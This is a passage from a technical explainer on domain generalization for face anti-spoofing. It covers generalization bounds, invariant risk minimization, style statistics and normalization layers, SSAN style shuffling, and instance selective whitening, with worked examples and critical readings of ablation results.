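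- $\varepsilon_T(h)$ and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ are the shares of target and source images that $h$ gets wrong.
- $\tfrac{1}{2}\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ measures how different the domains look to classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$. Any two classifiers disagree on some share of the source images and some share of the target images. This term is the largest gap between those two shares for any pair, and estimating it takes no labels.
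- The square root allows for chance in a sample of $m'$ unlabelled images from each domain. It grows with $d$, a measure of how flexible the classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ are, and shrinks as $m'$ grows.
- $\varepsilon^*$ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ achieves. If no classifier works in both domains, this term is large and the bound is useless.

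In the example of the invented sites A and B, suppose $\mathcal{H}$ has only two classifiers, one using paper texture and the other sharpness. They disagree on 24.5% of the training images and 62% of those at the new site, so the second term is the difference, 37.5 points. Texture has the lowest combined error, 20% in training plus 20% at the new site, so $\varepsilon^*$ is 40%. Without the square root, the bound for sharpness is 7.5 + 37.5 + 40 = 85%, and its real error at the new site is 70%. For texture, the bound is 97.5% and the real error is 20%.

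Both bounds are valid, but the worse classifier has the lower bound. Within a fixed set of classifiers, only the source error differs, so minimizing the bound selects the same shortcut as ERM. Changing the features can help because it changes which classifiers are in the set. If the features no longer recorded sharpness, only the texture classifier would remain, so the second term would be zero and the bound would drop to 60%.

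This reasoning requires images from the target. Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching*, derived a version for an unseen domain $U$. It compares $U$ with mixtures of the source domains, meaning collections drawn from them in proportions $\pi_i$:

$$R_U(h) \le \sum_i \pi_i R_i(h) + \gamma + d_{\max} + \Delta_f$$

Here $R_i$ is the average loss on source domain $i$, and $d_{\max}$ is the largest distance between any two source domains. $\gamma$ is the distance from the unseen domain to the nearest mixture, and $\Delta_f$ is the difference between the correct labelling rules, which is zero under covariate shift. Alignment lowers $d_{\max}$, but no term in the training loss measures $\gamma$, because there are no images from the unseen domain.

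In the example, texture and sharpness disagree on 26% of the images at A and 23% at B, but on 62% at the new site, which is at least 36 points more than in any mixture of A and B. Because A and B differ by only three points, a discriminator trained on them would detect very little for alignment to remove. If its only input were the sharpness cue, and that cue indicated "live" for half the images at each site, it would detect no difference, and alignment would leave the shortcut in place.

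Alignment can still help with a new camera if it happens to remove a property in which that camera also differs. If the training cameras have different colour casts and the features no longer carry any information about colour cast, a new cast should do little harm. But this depends on which domains are in the training set. Albuquerque and colleagues say that more varied training data make a small $\gamma$ more likely. *Domain-Specific Risk Minimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) adds strong data augmentation (artificially altered training images) as another way to reduce this distance.

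### Keeping the domain and fixing the direction

Sun and colleagues recommend the opposite of aligning features across domains. They argue that features aligned on a few training datasets can still shift on a new one. In their two-dimensional plots, the features of an adversarially trained network remain separated by domain, especially for the unseen dataset C. The plots suggest that features can carry domain information even after adversarial training, but they are weak evidence about the size of the gap because such plots distort distances.

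SA-FAS deliberately keeps that information. A contrastive loss, much like the triplet loss, separates the training images into six groups, live and spoof for each of three datasets. A second part of the training makes the direction from live to spoof the same in every dataset.

As a simplified example of why this could work, suppose each image has two features, one recording traces of a spoof and the other recording the camera.

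| | Live | Spoof |
|---|---|---|
| Site A | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) |
| Site B | (1, −2) | (−1, −2) |

The second number identifies the site perfectly, but a classifier that uses only the first number is right at both sites. A third camera whose images had a second number of 5 would cause no errors. The classifier would fail if a new camera changed the first number, or if the step from live to spoof pointed in a different direction for that camera. Sun and colleagues assume that similar kinds of attack produce a similar step regardless of the camera and surroundings, and they study only prints and replays.

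### Invariant risk minimization

To find a common direction, they start from the objective in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), usually shortened to IRM:

$$\min_{\phi,\,\beta^*} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}} R^e(\phi,\beta^*) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \beta^* \in \arg\min_{\beta} R^e(\phi,\beta)\;\;\text{for every } e\in\mathcal{E}$$

The first part is ERM. The condition requires the shared classifier $\beta^*$ to be the best one for each domain, given the features. This would rule out the sharpness shortcut, because the best classifier based on sharpness is 90% confident at A and 95% confident at B, so no single classifier is best at both. The best classifier based on texture is 80% confident at both. Unlike alignment, which only compares how features are distributed, IRM also compares what they imply about the label.

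*Fishr* (2021) describes the original test, Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. The task is to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so a classifier that identified every digit by its shape would be right 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label for 90% of the images in one training domain and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test domain. The ERM network relied on colour and did worse than chance in the test domain, while the IRM network relied on it less and did better.

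The objective is hard to optimize because it contains one optimization problem inside another. Every change to the features changes the best classifier for each domain, and midway through training there may be no classifier that is best for all of them. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) also points out that when samples are small, a truly stable cue could fail the strict condition because of sampling noise.

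The usual substitute, IRMv1, replaces the condition with a penalty:

$$\min_{\phi,\,\beta} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}} \Big[R^e(\phi,\beta) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{\beta} R^e(\phi,\beta)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

The gradient of a domain's loss, $\nabla_\beta R^e$, is zero at that domain's best classifier, and the penalty grows as the classifier moves away from it. (The original version fixes the classifier at the number 1 and trains only the features.) *An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization* (2023) notes that this simplification applies only to linear classifiers.

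*Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* found that the penalty can also be close to zero when the features are not invariant. This can happen when a large network fits every training image with high confidence, because its loss is then nearly flat in every domain whichever cue it uses. According to the same paper, the theoretical guarantee for IRMv1 requires more training domains than spurious cues. Three face datasets would allow at most two spurious cues, but resolution, blur, colour cast, lighting and background already make five. The method is also hard to tune. On Colored MNIST, the settings that *Fishr* lists came from a random search of 50 trials and include a penalty weight of about 91,257.

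Sun and colleagues avoid the penalty. Their version, PG-IRM, gives each domain its own classifier $\beta_e$ and gradually brings the classifiers together:

1. For the first 20 of 100 epochs (passes through the training data), each classifier trains on its own domain, while all of them share the features.
2. After that, every classifier still takes its usual gradient step, which gives $\tilde\beta_e$.
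3. The algorithm finds the other domain's classifier that is farthest away, $\beta_{\bar e}$, and moves $\tilde\beta_e$ a little towards it:

$$\beta_e \leftarrow \alpha\,\tilde\beta_e + (1-\alpha)\,\beta_{\bar e}, \qquad \alpha = 0.995$$

4. The features change too, to lower the average loss under the new classifiers.

The third step, the "projection" in "projected gradient", moves the classifier back into a permitted region around the others. Each move covers only 0.5% of the distance, so the features have time to adjust. On a new image, the system averages the scores of the three classifiers, which are nearly identical after training.

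Sun and colleagues prove that their formulation is equivalent to IRM. The formulation requires the distance between the domains' best classifiers to be at most $\alpha$ times itself, which is possible only if the distance is zero. The proof does not guarantee that training reaches a solution. Repeated averaging would eventually make the classifiers agree even if the features had not become invariant, so their agreement does not show that each is still the best for its own domain. The method also needs both live faces and spoofs from every domain.

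### What the ablation supports

Sun and colleagues compared these training methods on the same ResNet-18 network. They averaged the results over the four standard tests and the last ten epochs instead of using test data to choose the best snapshot. Published methods did much worse when re-tested this way. VREx penalises differences in loss between domains, and IB-IRM adds to IRM a penalty on how much information the features carry.

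| Training method | HTER (%) | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.22 | 1.26 |
| Adversarial alignment | 17.93 | 1.02 |
| IRMv1 | 17.41 | 0.77 |
| IB-IRM | 17.57 | 0.74 |
| VREx | 25.02 | 1.92 |
| ERM with SSDG's grouping | 17.91 | 1.05 |
| ERM with six separate groups | 17.03 | 1.73 |
| PG-IRM | 15.58 | 0.96 |
| SA-FAS (PG-IRM with six groups) | 14.25 | 0.79 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the error over the last ten epochs. It measures how much the error fluctuates at the end of training, but not how much it would vary between runs started from different random weights. Epochs of the same run are not independent, so ten of them are much weaker evidence than ten separate runs.

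Six of the nine methods, including ERM and adversarial alignment, fall between 17.0% and 17.9%. That range is smaller than the spread of ERM alone, so the table can't be used to rank the six. It provides no evidence that alignment helped or hurt, although Sun and colleagues argue that alignment can backfire. These results fit the DomainBed study's finding that well-tuned ERM is hard to beat on general image datasets.

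VREx was worse by almost eight points, too large a gap to be explained by fluctuations late in training, though poor settings could explain it. PG-IRM beat ERM by 1.6 points, not much more than either method's spread, and a repeat with new random weights might shrink or reverse the difference. The full SA-FAS beat ERM by 3.0 points, more than twice either spread. This is the best evidence in the table that a shared direction helps, but it still needs to be confirmed with repeated runs.

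Separating the groups barely changed the HTER of ERM (17.0% against 17.2%) but lowered that of PG-IRM by 1.3 points. This is the expected result if keeping domain information helps only when the classifier can ignore it, but a gap this small could also be due to chance.

Sun and colleagues also report that snapshots with a smaller angle between the classifier's direction and the line from the average live face to the average spoof in the test data had a higher AUC on the unseen dataset. A classifier that points along that line will usually separate the test images well, so the correlation does little to explain why the direction transferred.

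### The objection to dataset labels

All these methods except plain ERM need a domain label for each image, which in practice is the dataset it came from. One of Zhou and colleagues' two criticisms of methods that use these labels to align features is that datasets are too coarse to serve as domains. For example, a discriminator that only separates C from I and M does not directly train the network to ignore the differences between C's three levels of image quality. In a plot by Sun and colleagues, some images from C lie near the high-resolution dataset O and others near the low-resolution images of M and I, which supports this criticism. An earlier method, D²AM, instead divided the training images into artificial domains, but its designers still had to choose the number of domains by hand.

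The other criticism is that matching distributions does not make each channel insensitive to style (properties such as colour and blur). Suppose one channel responds to warm light, and half the images in every dataset have warm light. The channel's values then have the same distribution in every dataset, so a discriminator given only this channel cannot tell the datasets apart. But an individual face's score may still change with the lighting. Zhou and colleagues therefore compare each image's features with a restyled version of them, and suppress the between-channel correlations that change most.

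The first criticism also applies to SA-FAS, because its six groups and three classifiers depend on dataset labels. For example, its training aligns the live-to-spoof direction across O, C and I, but does nothing to align it across the good and bad cameras within C. Finer labels would help only if each smaller domain still had both live faces and spoofs.

The second criticism is much less of a problem for SA-FAS, which does not try to match distributions or make every channel insensitive. A channel may respond strongly to warm light as long as that response does not move the image across the boundary between live and spoof. Zhou and colleagues would need to show that such responses do move images across the boundary, not just that SA-FAS lacks a guarantee for each channel. Their own approach carries a risk that SA-FAS is designed to avoid. If a channel responds both to a camera's blur and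 to the blur of a reprinted photo, making it insensitive to blur removes some of the evidence of a spoof.

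## Style as channel statistics, and why evidence of a spoof is partly style

To make features insensitive to a camera, a method needs a way to measure what the camera changed. Many face anti-spoofing methods use a measure from style transfer, a technique for repainting photographs in the style of famous artworks.

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, combined the scene in a photo with the colours and brushwork of a painting. They took a network already trained to recognise objects and left its weights alone. Starting from an image of random noise, they adjusted the pixels until the image matched the photo's features in one deep layer and certain statistics of the painting in five layers. If $F_{ik}$ is the value of channel $i$ at position $k$, those statistics are the entries of the Gram matrix:

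$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

An entry in the matrix is large when two channels respond strongly at the same positions. If one channel detects yellow and another detects short curved strokes, their entry is large for a painting full of yellow curved strokes. Each entry is a sum over every position, so rearranging the positions would not change it. The matrix therefore records colour and texture but not the layout of the scene. Gatys and colleagues called this information "style" and the information in the deep features "content", but conceded that the two "cannot be completely disentangled".

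The Gram matrix combines simpler statistics. Dividing by the number of positions, $HW$, gives

$$\frac{G_{ij}}{HW} = \mu_i\mu_j + C_{ij}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the mean of channel $i$ and $C_{ij}$ is the covariance of channels $i$ and $j$. For a single channel, this is the squared mean plus the variance, so a channel with mean 3 and standard deviation 4 has the same entry (25) as one with mean 4 and standard deviation 3. A review, *Neural Style Transfer* (2017), describes this ambiguity as the main reason why optimization with Gram matrices is unstable. It also lists the channels' means and variances as an alternative description of style.

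Style transfer is closely related to domain alignment methods. In *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2017) proved that matching two Gram matrices is equivalent to minimizing a standard measure of distance between two feature distributions. They concluded that style transfer is a form of domain adaptation in which each domain is a single image.

### Instance and batch normalization

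Normalization layers rescale features inside a network, originally to make training easier. For image $n$ in a batch, both batch normalization (BN) and instance normalization (IN) compute

$$\gamma_i\,\frac{F_{nik}-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta_i$$

where $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$ are learned numbers for each channel and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The two differ in the set of values from which they calculate the mean:

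$$\mu_i^{\text{BN}} = \frac{1}{NHW}\sum_{n}\sum_{k}F_{nik}, \qquad \mu_{ni}^{\text{IN}} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{k}F_{nik}$$

BN averages over all $N$ images in the batch, while IN uses one image at a time. The variances $\sigma^2$ follow the same pattern.

Suppose a channel has the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 for one photo, and a second camera doubles each value and adds 10. The table leaves out $\gamma$ and $\beta$ and treats the two photos as a batch.

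| | Original values | After BN | After IN |
|---|---|---|---|
| First camera | 2, 4, 6, 8 | −1.27, −1.03, −0.78, −0.54 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Second camera | 14, 18, 22, 26 | 0.18, 0.66, 1.15, 1.63 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

The channel still separates the cameras perfectly after BN, but not at all after IN. At inference, BN normally uses averages stored during training instead of the batch's statistics, so it does not remove a new camera's offset. IN calculates new statistics for every image.

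*Instance Normalization* (Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, 2016) introduced instance normalization (IN) for fast style transfer, because a repainted picture should not depend on the contrast of the original photo. Huang and Belongie (2017) tested that explanation in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*. They gave all the training photos the same contrast, and networks with IN still learned faster than networks with batch normalization (BN). When they converted all the photos to the same style, most of the advantage disappeared. This suggests that IN removes style more generally, including contrast.

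They also showed that replacing the statistics is enough to transfer a style. Their operation, AdaIN, gives the features $x$ of one image the means and standard deviations of another image's features $y$:

$$\text{AdaIN}(x,y) = \sigma(y)\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \mu(y)$$

Neither IN nor AdaIN changes the correlations between channels, which instance whitening pushes towards zero.

### The argument that spoof evidence is style-like

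A model for street scenes labels the parts of an image as road, car and so on. Fog changes the colours and contrast, but a car keeps its shape. The label belongs to the content, so the model can discard much of the style. In face anti-spoofing, a good replay has the same eyes, nose and mouth in the same places as the live face. The argument that style matters more here has three premises:

1. The means, variances and correlations of a layer's channels record an image's colour and texture.
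2. Much of the evidence of a print or replay is colour or texture, such as moiré patterns, print grain and distorted colours.
3. Cameras, lighting and compression change the same statistics.

If all three are true, removing every style statistic also removes some evidence of a spoof, while keeping them all preserves traces of the camera. In the numerical example, IN would erase the difference just as completely if the second row came from a screen replay instead of another camera.

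Instance normalization (IN) removes each channel's average level and overall strength but keeps the relative pattern, so it does not erase texture altogether. Later layers can still detect a ripple across a cheek, for example. Evidence that consists only of an overall colour shift is more vulnerable.

The claim about prints and replays has good support. *Spectra* (2026), which tests a deepfake detector on the four standard datasets, attributes the traces of presentation attacks to recapture noise, printing artefacts and mismatches in shading or reflection. But the edge of a phone or a missing depth profile is closer to content, and some masks lack screen texture. *From Intuition to Investigation* describes a language model that can call image-analysis tools. In one mask example, a tool that searches for periodic patterns found no strong evidence, and the model relied on the mask's shape and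 a separate texture test.

Evidence of a spoof could also overlap only partly with the camera's traces. A Fourier transform splits an image into waves, with gradual changes such as lighting at low frequencies and fine detail at high ones. If cameras mostly affected low frequencies and spoofs mostly affected high ones, a filter could separate their effects. Jiang and colleagues describe a 2024 method that relies on this assumption and randomly masks low frequencies during training.

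*Primitive-Driven Compositional Forensic Visual Prompting for Open-World Face Anti-Spoofing* compares two kinds of prompt, which are extra inputs that steer a pretrained model. Its visual prompts, designed to represent spoof cues, had more energy at middle and high frequencies than text prompts. This is weak evidence about which frequencies carry spoof cues, because it measures the prompts and not the difference between live faces and spoofs. Sensor noise, blur and compression also affect fine detail, so spoof cues and style are unlikely to separate cleanly by frequency.

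### Mixing the two normalizations

If IN discards too much and BN too little, a network could use some of each. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Normalized Representation Learning for Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing*, built a method called ANRL that normalizes the features both ways and blends the results separately for each channel $c$:

$$Y_c = \alpha_c X_c^{\text{BN}} + (1-\alpha_c)X_c^{\text{IN}}$$

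A small sub-network sets $\alpha_c$ for each image. It takes the mean of every channel and outputs one weight for BN and one for IN. $\alpha_c$ is BN's share of the total, so a dim photo can get a different blend from a bright one. Liu and colleagues used meta-learning to train the sub-network to handle new domains. At each step they held back some of the source domains, made a trial update using the rest, and then made the real update from the errors on both parts.

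They compared several normalizations with this training procedure, using I, C and M as sources and O as the unseen dataset.

| Normalization | HTER (%) |
|---|---|
| BN only | 23.37 |
| IN only | 21.86 |
| Equal blend | 20.65 |
| Learned blend, the same for every image | 19.72 |
| Learned blend for each image | 17.61 |

Two further losses, one to mix the domains and one to separate live faces from spoofs, lowered the HTER to 15.67%. Liu and colleagues also report that IN did better than BN on the unseen dataset but worse on the source datasets, as the argument predicts if IN removes useful evidence along with the camera's traces. However, the gap between IN and BN on O is only 1.5 points, and the runs were not repeated. They also say that BN can do better when the new domain resembles the old ones.

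Each blend of instance normalization (IN) and batch normalization (BN) began with equal weights. After training, the shallow layers had moved towards IN and the deep layers towards BN. Liu and colleagues attribute this to shallow layers containing more domain-related style. But shallow layers also detect fine textures such as print grain, so their shift towards IN suggests that enough of the spoof evidence survives normalization, or that the benefit of removing the camera's traces outweighed the loss of evidence.

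### How SSAN divides style

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Generalization via Shuffled Style Assembly for Face Anti-Spoofing*, tried to separate liveness-related style, such as the texture of paper, from domain-specific style, such as the brightness of a room. Their network, SSAN, learns to do this without labels for the two kinds of style, by exchanging styles between images.

After some shared layers, the network splits into two streams. The content stream uses BN and is meant to record the general structure of a face. Wang and colleagues assume that this structure is similar for live faces and spoofs in every dataset, so they apply adversarial alignment only to the content features. The style stream uses IN and collects features from several layers, because brightness affects large areas and paper texture affects small ones. Although IN removes each channel's mean and variance,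 the stream can still describe texture from the remaining pattern.

Each training step then works as follows:

1. The network computes content features $f_c(x_i)$ and style features $f_s(x_i)$ for every image in the batch.
2. It combines each image's content with its own style. A small sub-network turns the style features into a scale and an offset for each channel, and AdaIN applies them to the content. The result is the self-assembled feature $S(x_i,x_i)$, from which the classifier predicts live or spoof.
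3. It shuffles the batch and combines the content of $x_i$ with the style of another image, $x_{i^*}$. This gives the shuffled feature $S(x_i,x_{i^*})$.
4. A contrastive loss moves the shuffled feature towards or away from the self-assembled one.

The contrastive loss is

$$L_{\text{con}} = -\sum_i s_i \cos\big(S(x_i,x_i),\,S(x_i,x_{i^*})\big)$$

with $s_i = +1$ if $x_i$ and $x_{i^*}$ have the same label and $s_i = -1$ if they do not. The cosine is 1 when two features point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Training treats the self-assembled feature as a fixed anchor (a "stop-gradient"), so this loss changes the network only through the shuffled feature.

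Suppose $x_i$ is a live face from dataset C. If the borrowed style comes from a live face in O, the loss pulls the two features together, which trains the network to ignore the difference between the cameras. If the style comes from a spoof in C, the loss pushes them apart, even though both faces come from the same dataset. The network can meet both conditions only if the style features affect the result through whatever differs between live faces and spoofs.

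This sign rule assumes that the style carries the label. It requires live content with a spoof's style to move away from "live", and spoof content with a live face's style to move away from "spoof". The second requirement may be wrong for a rigid mask, whose shape is part of the evidence. Wang and colleagues did report very poor results on a mask dataset in their larger twelve-dataset benchmark. They suggest two causes in their supplement: the training data had few masks, and masks made of resin, silicone, paper and plastic differ so much in texture that they may confuse the contrastive learning.

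### What the SSAN ablation shows

Wang and colleagues removed or replaced one component at a time. The table gives the HTER in per cent for the ResNet-18 version.

| Version | Unseen M | Unseen C | Unseen I | Unseen O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SSAN | 6.67 | 10.00 | 8.88 | 13.72 | 9.82 |
| No contrastive loss | 12.08 | 12.59 | 10.75 | 15.31 | 12.68 |
| Contrastive loss on unshuffled features | 11.25 | 12.04 | 12.50 | 15.80 | 12.90 |
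| Direct label supervision instead of contrast | 11.67 | 14.63 | 11.38 | 15.21 | 13.22 |
| No stop-gradient | 11.25 | 11.30 | 9.00 | 14.06 | 11.40 |
| No adversarial loss | 10.83 | 14.26 | 12.25 | 14.27 | 12.90 |

The contrastive loss cut the HTER on M by 5.4 points, from 12.08% to 6.67%, but by only 1.6 to 2.6 points on the other datasets. The result on M is the least reliable of the four because the dataset is so small. A second version, built on a network that predicts depth maps, also did better with the loss in all four tests, by 0.7 to 3.0 points. Because the loss helped in all eight tests, the benefit is likely real, but it is probably about two points, much less than the 5.4 points on M.

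Contrastive learning on unshuffled features did not help on average, so exchanging styles seems necessary. Direct supervision did even worse, possibly because a mixture of live content and spoof style has no obviously correct label, and a loss that only moves the mixture closer or farther away is less strict.

The supplement has a more direct test of whether style contains evidence of a spoof. With M unseen, the depth version had an HTER of 19.58% and an AUC of 90.38% using only style features, compared with 10.42% and 94.76% using the combined features. Style features are therefore informative on their own, but without a result for content features alone, we can't tell which contribute more. Most of SSAN's remaining errors involved poor lighting, distorted colours or blur, so domain-specific style still caused errors.

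### Later tests of whether style carries the label

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Face Anti-spoofing via Finer Domain Partition and Disentangling Liveness-irrelevant Factors*, object that exchanging styles between live faces and spoofs makes the label uncertain. In their system, SSAN's shuffling gave an HTER of 10.00% on M, while exchanging styles only between faces with the same label gave 7.41%. Their algorithm keeps the snapshot that does best on the target data, so both figures are probably too low, and the gap between them is small for M.

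In *DINOFAS*, Ibrahim, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison across all four tests. Their detector adapts DINOv3, a large pretrained network that divides an image into patches and computes a list of features for each. During training, a module shifts the means and standard deviations of some of these features towards those of another image.

| Style mixing during training | Average HTER (%) |
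|---|---|
| None | 13.32 |
| Between any two faces, middle layers | 13.36 |
| Same label only, middle layers | 9.09 |
| Same label only, early layers | 13.67 |
| Same label only, late layers | 14.02 |

Mixing helped only when both faces had the same label, as one would expect if the statistics carry evidence of a spoof. But mixing across labels was no worse than no mixing, so if it destroyed important evidence, the loss must have been about as large as the gain from ignoring the camera. The results are also hard to interpret because a plain classifier on the same pretrained network, with light fine-tuning, had an HTER of 10.85%, better than all but the best version in the table, so the module may mainly be repairing a weakness in the rest of the design.

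Both papers found little benefit from exchanging styles in the earliest layers. Yang and colleagues reported an HTER of 12.92% when they exchanged styles only in shallow layers and 7.92% when they did so only in deep ones. In their plots, shallow exchanges moved some features up to or across the boundary between live and spoof, even though the two faces in each exchange had the same label. This suggests that shallow statistics strongly influence the decision, but it doesn't show whether that influence comes from the spoof's texture or the camera's.

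Some researchers still treat these statistics purely as a nuisance. *Decoupled Representation Learning for Face Presentation Attack Detection under Smart Glass Capture* (2026) assigns blur, lighting and similar effects to a separate style branch to keep them out of the features used to detect spoofs. That branch could also capture the blur of a reprinted photo, which is evidence of a spoof.

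## Whitening only the style-sensitive correlations of each image

Instance normalization keeps the correlations between channels, which also encode style. Whitening also removes these correlations, but some of them carry useful information. In *RobustNet*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2021) therefore introduced instance selective whitening, which suppresses only the correlations that change when an image's colours or sharpness change. They developed it for street scenes, and Zhou and colleagues later adapted it to faces.

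### The whitening transformation

Let $X$ be the features of one image, with a row for each of the $C$ channels and a column for each of the $HW$ positions. If $\mu$ is the column of channel means and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, the covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{HW}(X-\mu\mathbf{1}^\top)(X-\mu\mathbf{1}^\top)^\top$$

Its diagonal contains the variance of each channel, and entry $(i,j)$ is the covariance of channels $i$ and $j$. The aim of whitening is to find new features $\tilde X$ whose covariance matrix is the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The solution is to subtract the means and multiply by the inverse square root of $\Sigma$:

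$$\tilde X = \Sigma^{-1/2}(X-\mu\mathbf{1}^\top)$$

The new covariance matrix is then $\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1/2} = I$.

The standard way to calculate $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ is eigendecomposition, which factors $\Sigma$ as $Q\Lambda Q^\top$. The columns of $Q$ are directions along which the features vary without correlation, and the diagonal of $\Lambda$ contains the eigenvalues, which are the variances along those directions. The inverse square root is $Q\Lambda^{-1/2}Q^\top$, where $\Lambda^{-1/2}$ replaces each eigenvalue with one over its square root.

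Suppose two channels have variance 1 and correlation 0.8. The eigenvalues are 1.8, for the pattern that the channels share, and 0.2, for the difference between them. This gives

$$\Sigma^{-1/2} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.49 & -0.75 \\ -0.75 & 1.49 \end{pmatrix}$$

so each new channel is 1.49 times the old one minus 0.75 times the other. Relative to the shared pattern, whitening triples the difference between the channels. This is helpful if the shared pattern comes from the lighting, but harmful if it comes from an object and the difference is mostly noise.

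The calculation also takes a lot of computation. The work in an eigendecomposition grows roughly with the cube of $C$, and instance whitening needs a new one for every image at every whitened layer. Choi and colleagues add that eigendecomposition obstructs backpropagation, the step that works out how each weight should change. One reason is that the gradient formula divides by the differences between eigenvalues, which can be close to zero.

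Newton's method can approximate the inverse square root by repeated matrix multiplication instead. *Switchable Whitening for Deep Representation Learning* (2019) reports that this was significantly faster, with comparable accuracy. Even so, in a timing test by Choi and colleagues, iterative whitening increased a network's time per image from 10.5 to 40.3 milliseconds.

### Replacing the calculation with a loss

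GDWCT, a 2019 method for changing the style of images, avoids the calculation by adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{DWT}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|\Sigma - I\|_1\big]$$

This is the average distance between the entries of $\Sigma$ and those of the identity matrix. To reduce it, the network learns filters whose outputs are less correlated. The penalty applies only during training, so it adds no computation when the network is in use. However, it does not guarantee that the features of a new image will be uncorrelated.

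Choi and colleagues point out that the two parts of this penalty conflict. Treat each channel, after subtracting its mean, as a vector $x_i$ of $HW$ values, and let $\theta$ be the angle between $x_i$ and $x_j$. Then

$$\Sigma_{ii} = \frac{|x_i|^2}{HW}, \qquad \Sigma_{ij} = \frac{|x_i|\,|x_j|\cos\theta}{HW}$$

where $\cos\theta$ is the correlation. The penalty pulls $\Sigma_{ii}$ towards 1 and $\Sigma_{ij}$ towards 0. Suppose two channels have a standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, so their variances are 0.25 and their covariance is 0.2. Doubling both channels brings the variances to 1 but raises the covariance to 0.8. Shrinking them lowers the covariance but moves the variances farther from 1. The identity matrix satisfies both goals, so they are compatible in principle, but during training they pull the size of each channel in opposite directions.

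Instance normalization solves this problem by giving every channel a variance of 1. The diagonal of the covariance matrix is then already correct, and the off-diagonal entries are the correlations between channels. Training can then reduce the penalty only by changing the angles between channels.

### From every pair to the sensitive ones

Choi and colleagues developed three versions of the loss, all of which use the covariance matrix $\Sigma_s$ of the normalized features. The first, instance whitening, penalizes every correlation:

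$$L_{\text{IW}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|\Sigma_s \odot M\|_1\big]$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two matrices entry by entry. $M$ has ones above the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each pair of channels counts once. A layer with 64 channels has 2,016 pairs.

The second version, instance-relaxed whitening, allows some correlation to remain:

$$L_{\text{IRW}} = \max\big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,\|\Sigma_s \odot M\|_1\big] - \delta,\; 0\big)$$

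The best margin $\delta$ tested was 1/64. If the average is over 2,016 pairs, this margin would allow 39 of them to keep a correlation of 0.8 while all the others fell to zero. But the margin limits only the average, so nothing ensures that the remaining correlations are the useful ones.

Instance selective whitening, the third version, chooses the pairs in advance:

1. The network trains for five epochs with instance normalization but no whitening loss, so that its filters and their correlations settle.
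2. An algorithm makes an altered copy of each image by randomly changing its colours (colour jitter) and blurring it. It computes $\Sigma_s$ for the original and for the copy.
3. For each pair of channels, it calculates the variance of the two correlations. If they are $a$ and $b$, the variance is $\left(\frac{a-b}{2}\right)^2$. The average over all images is the pair's sensitivity, $V_{ij}$.
4. A clustering method called k-means sorts the pairs into three groups by sensitivity. The lowest group is exempt, and the pairs in the other two make up the selective mask $\tilde M$.
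5. Training continues with $\tilde M$ in place of $M$.

The example below uses one image and four invented pairs.

| Pair | Correlation in original | Correlation in copy | Variance | Suppressed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.09 | Yes |
| B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.04 | Yes |
| C | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.0001 | No |
| D | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | No |

Pair A's correlations are both 0.3 from their mean of 0.5, so their variance is 0.09. Pair C's are only 0.01 from their mean, so their variance is 0.0001. Full whitening would push C's correlation of 0.60 towards zero too, while the selective loss leaves it alone. Pair D loses four-fifths of its correlation but still counts as insensitive because the criterion uses absolute changes.

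The word "instance" refers to the correlations, which the loss computes separately for each image. The mask itself is the same for every image.

Choi and colleagues apply the loss at three early points in the network, where earlier work had found most of the style information. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + 0.6 \cdot \frac{1}{3}\sum_{l=1}^{3} L_{\text{ISW}}^{\,l}$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss on the labels.

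### Results on street scenes

The test task was semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, sky and so on. The usual measure is the mean intersection over union (mIoU), a score calculated for each class and averaged over all classes. The score for a class is the number of pixels the network correctly assigns to it, divided by the number that belong to it in the network's output, the true labels or both. If 100 pixels show a car and the network marks 100 pixels as car, 60 of them correctly, the score for cars is 60/140, or 43%.

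In the main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on GTAV, a set of images from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The unseen test sets were three collections of real photos (Cityscapes, mostly from Germany; BDD-100K, from the United States; and Mapillary, from around the world) and another synthetic set, SYNTHIA. The table gives the mIoU in per cent, averaged over three runs. "Normalization only" is IBN-Net, an earlier design that adds instance normalization at the same three points.

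| Method | Cityscapes | BDD-100K | Mapillary | Average of real photos | SYNTHIA | GTAV (source) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 28.95 | 25.14 | 28.18 | 27.42 | 26.23 | 73.45 |
| Normalization only | 33.85 | 32.30 | 37.75 | 34.63 | 27.90 | 72.90 |
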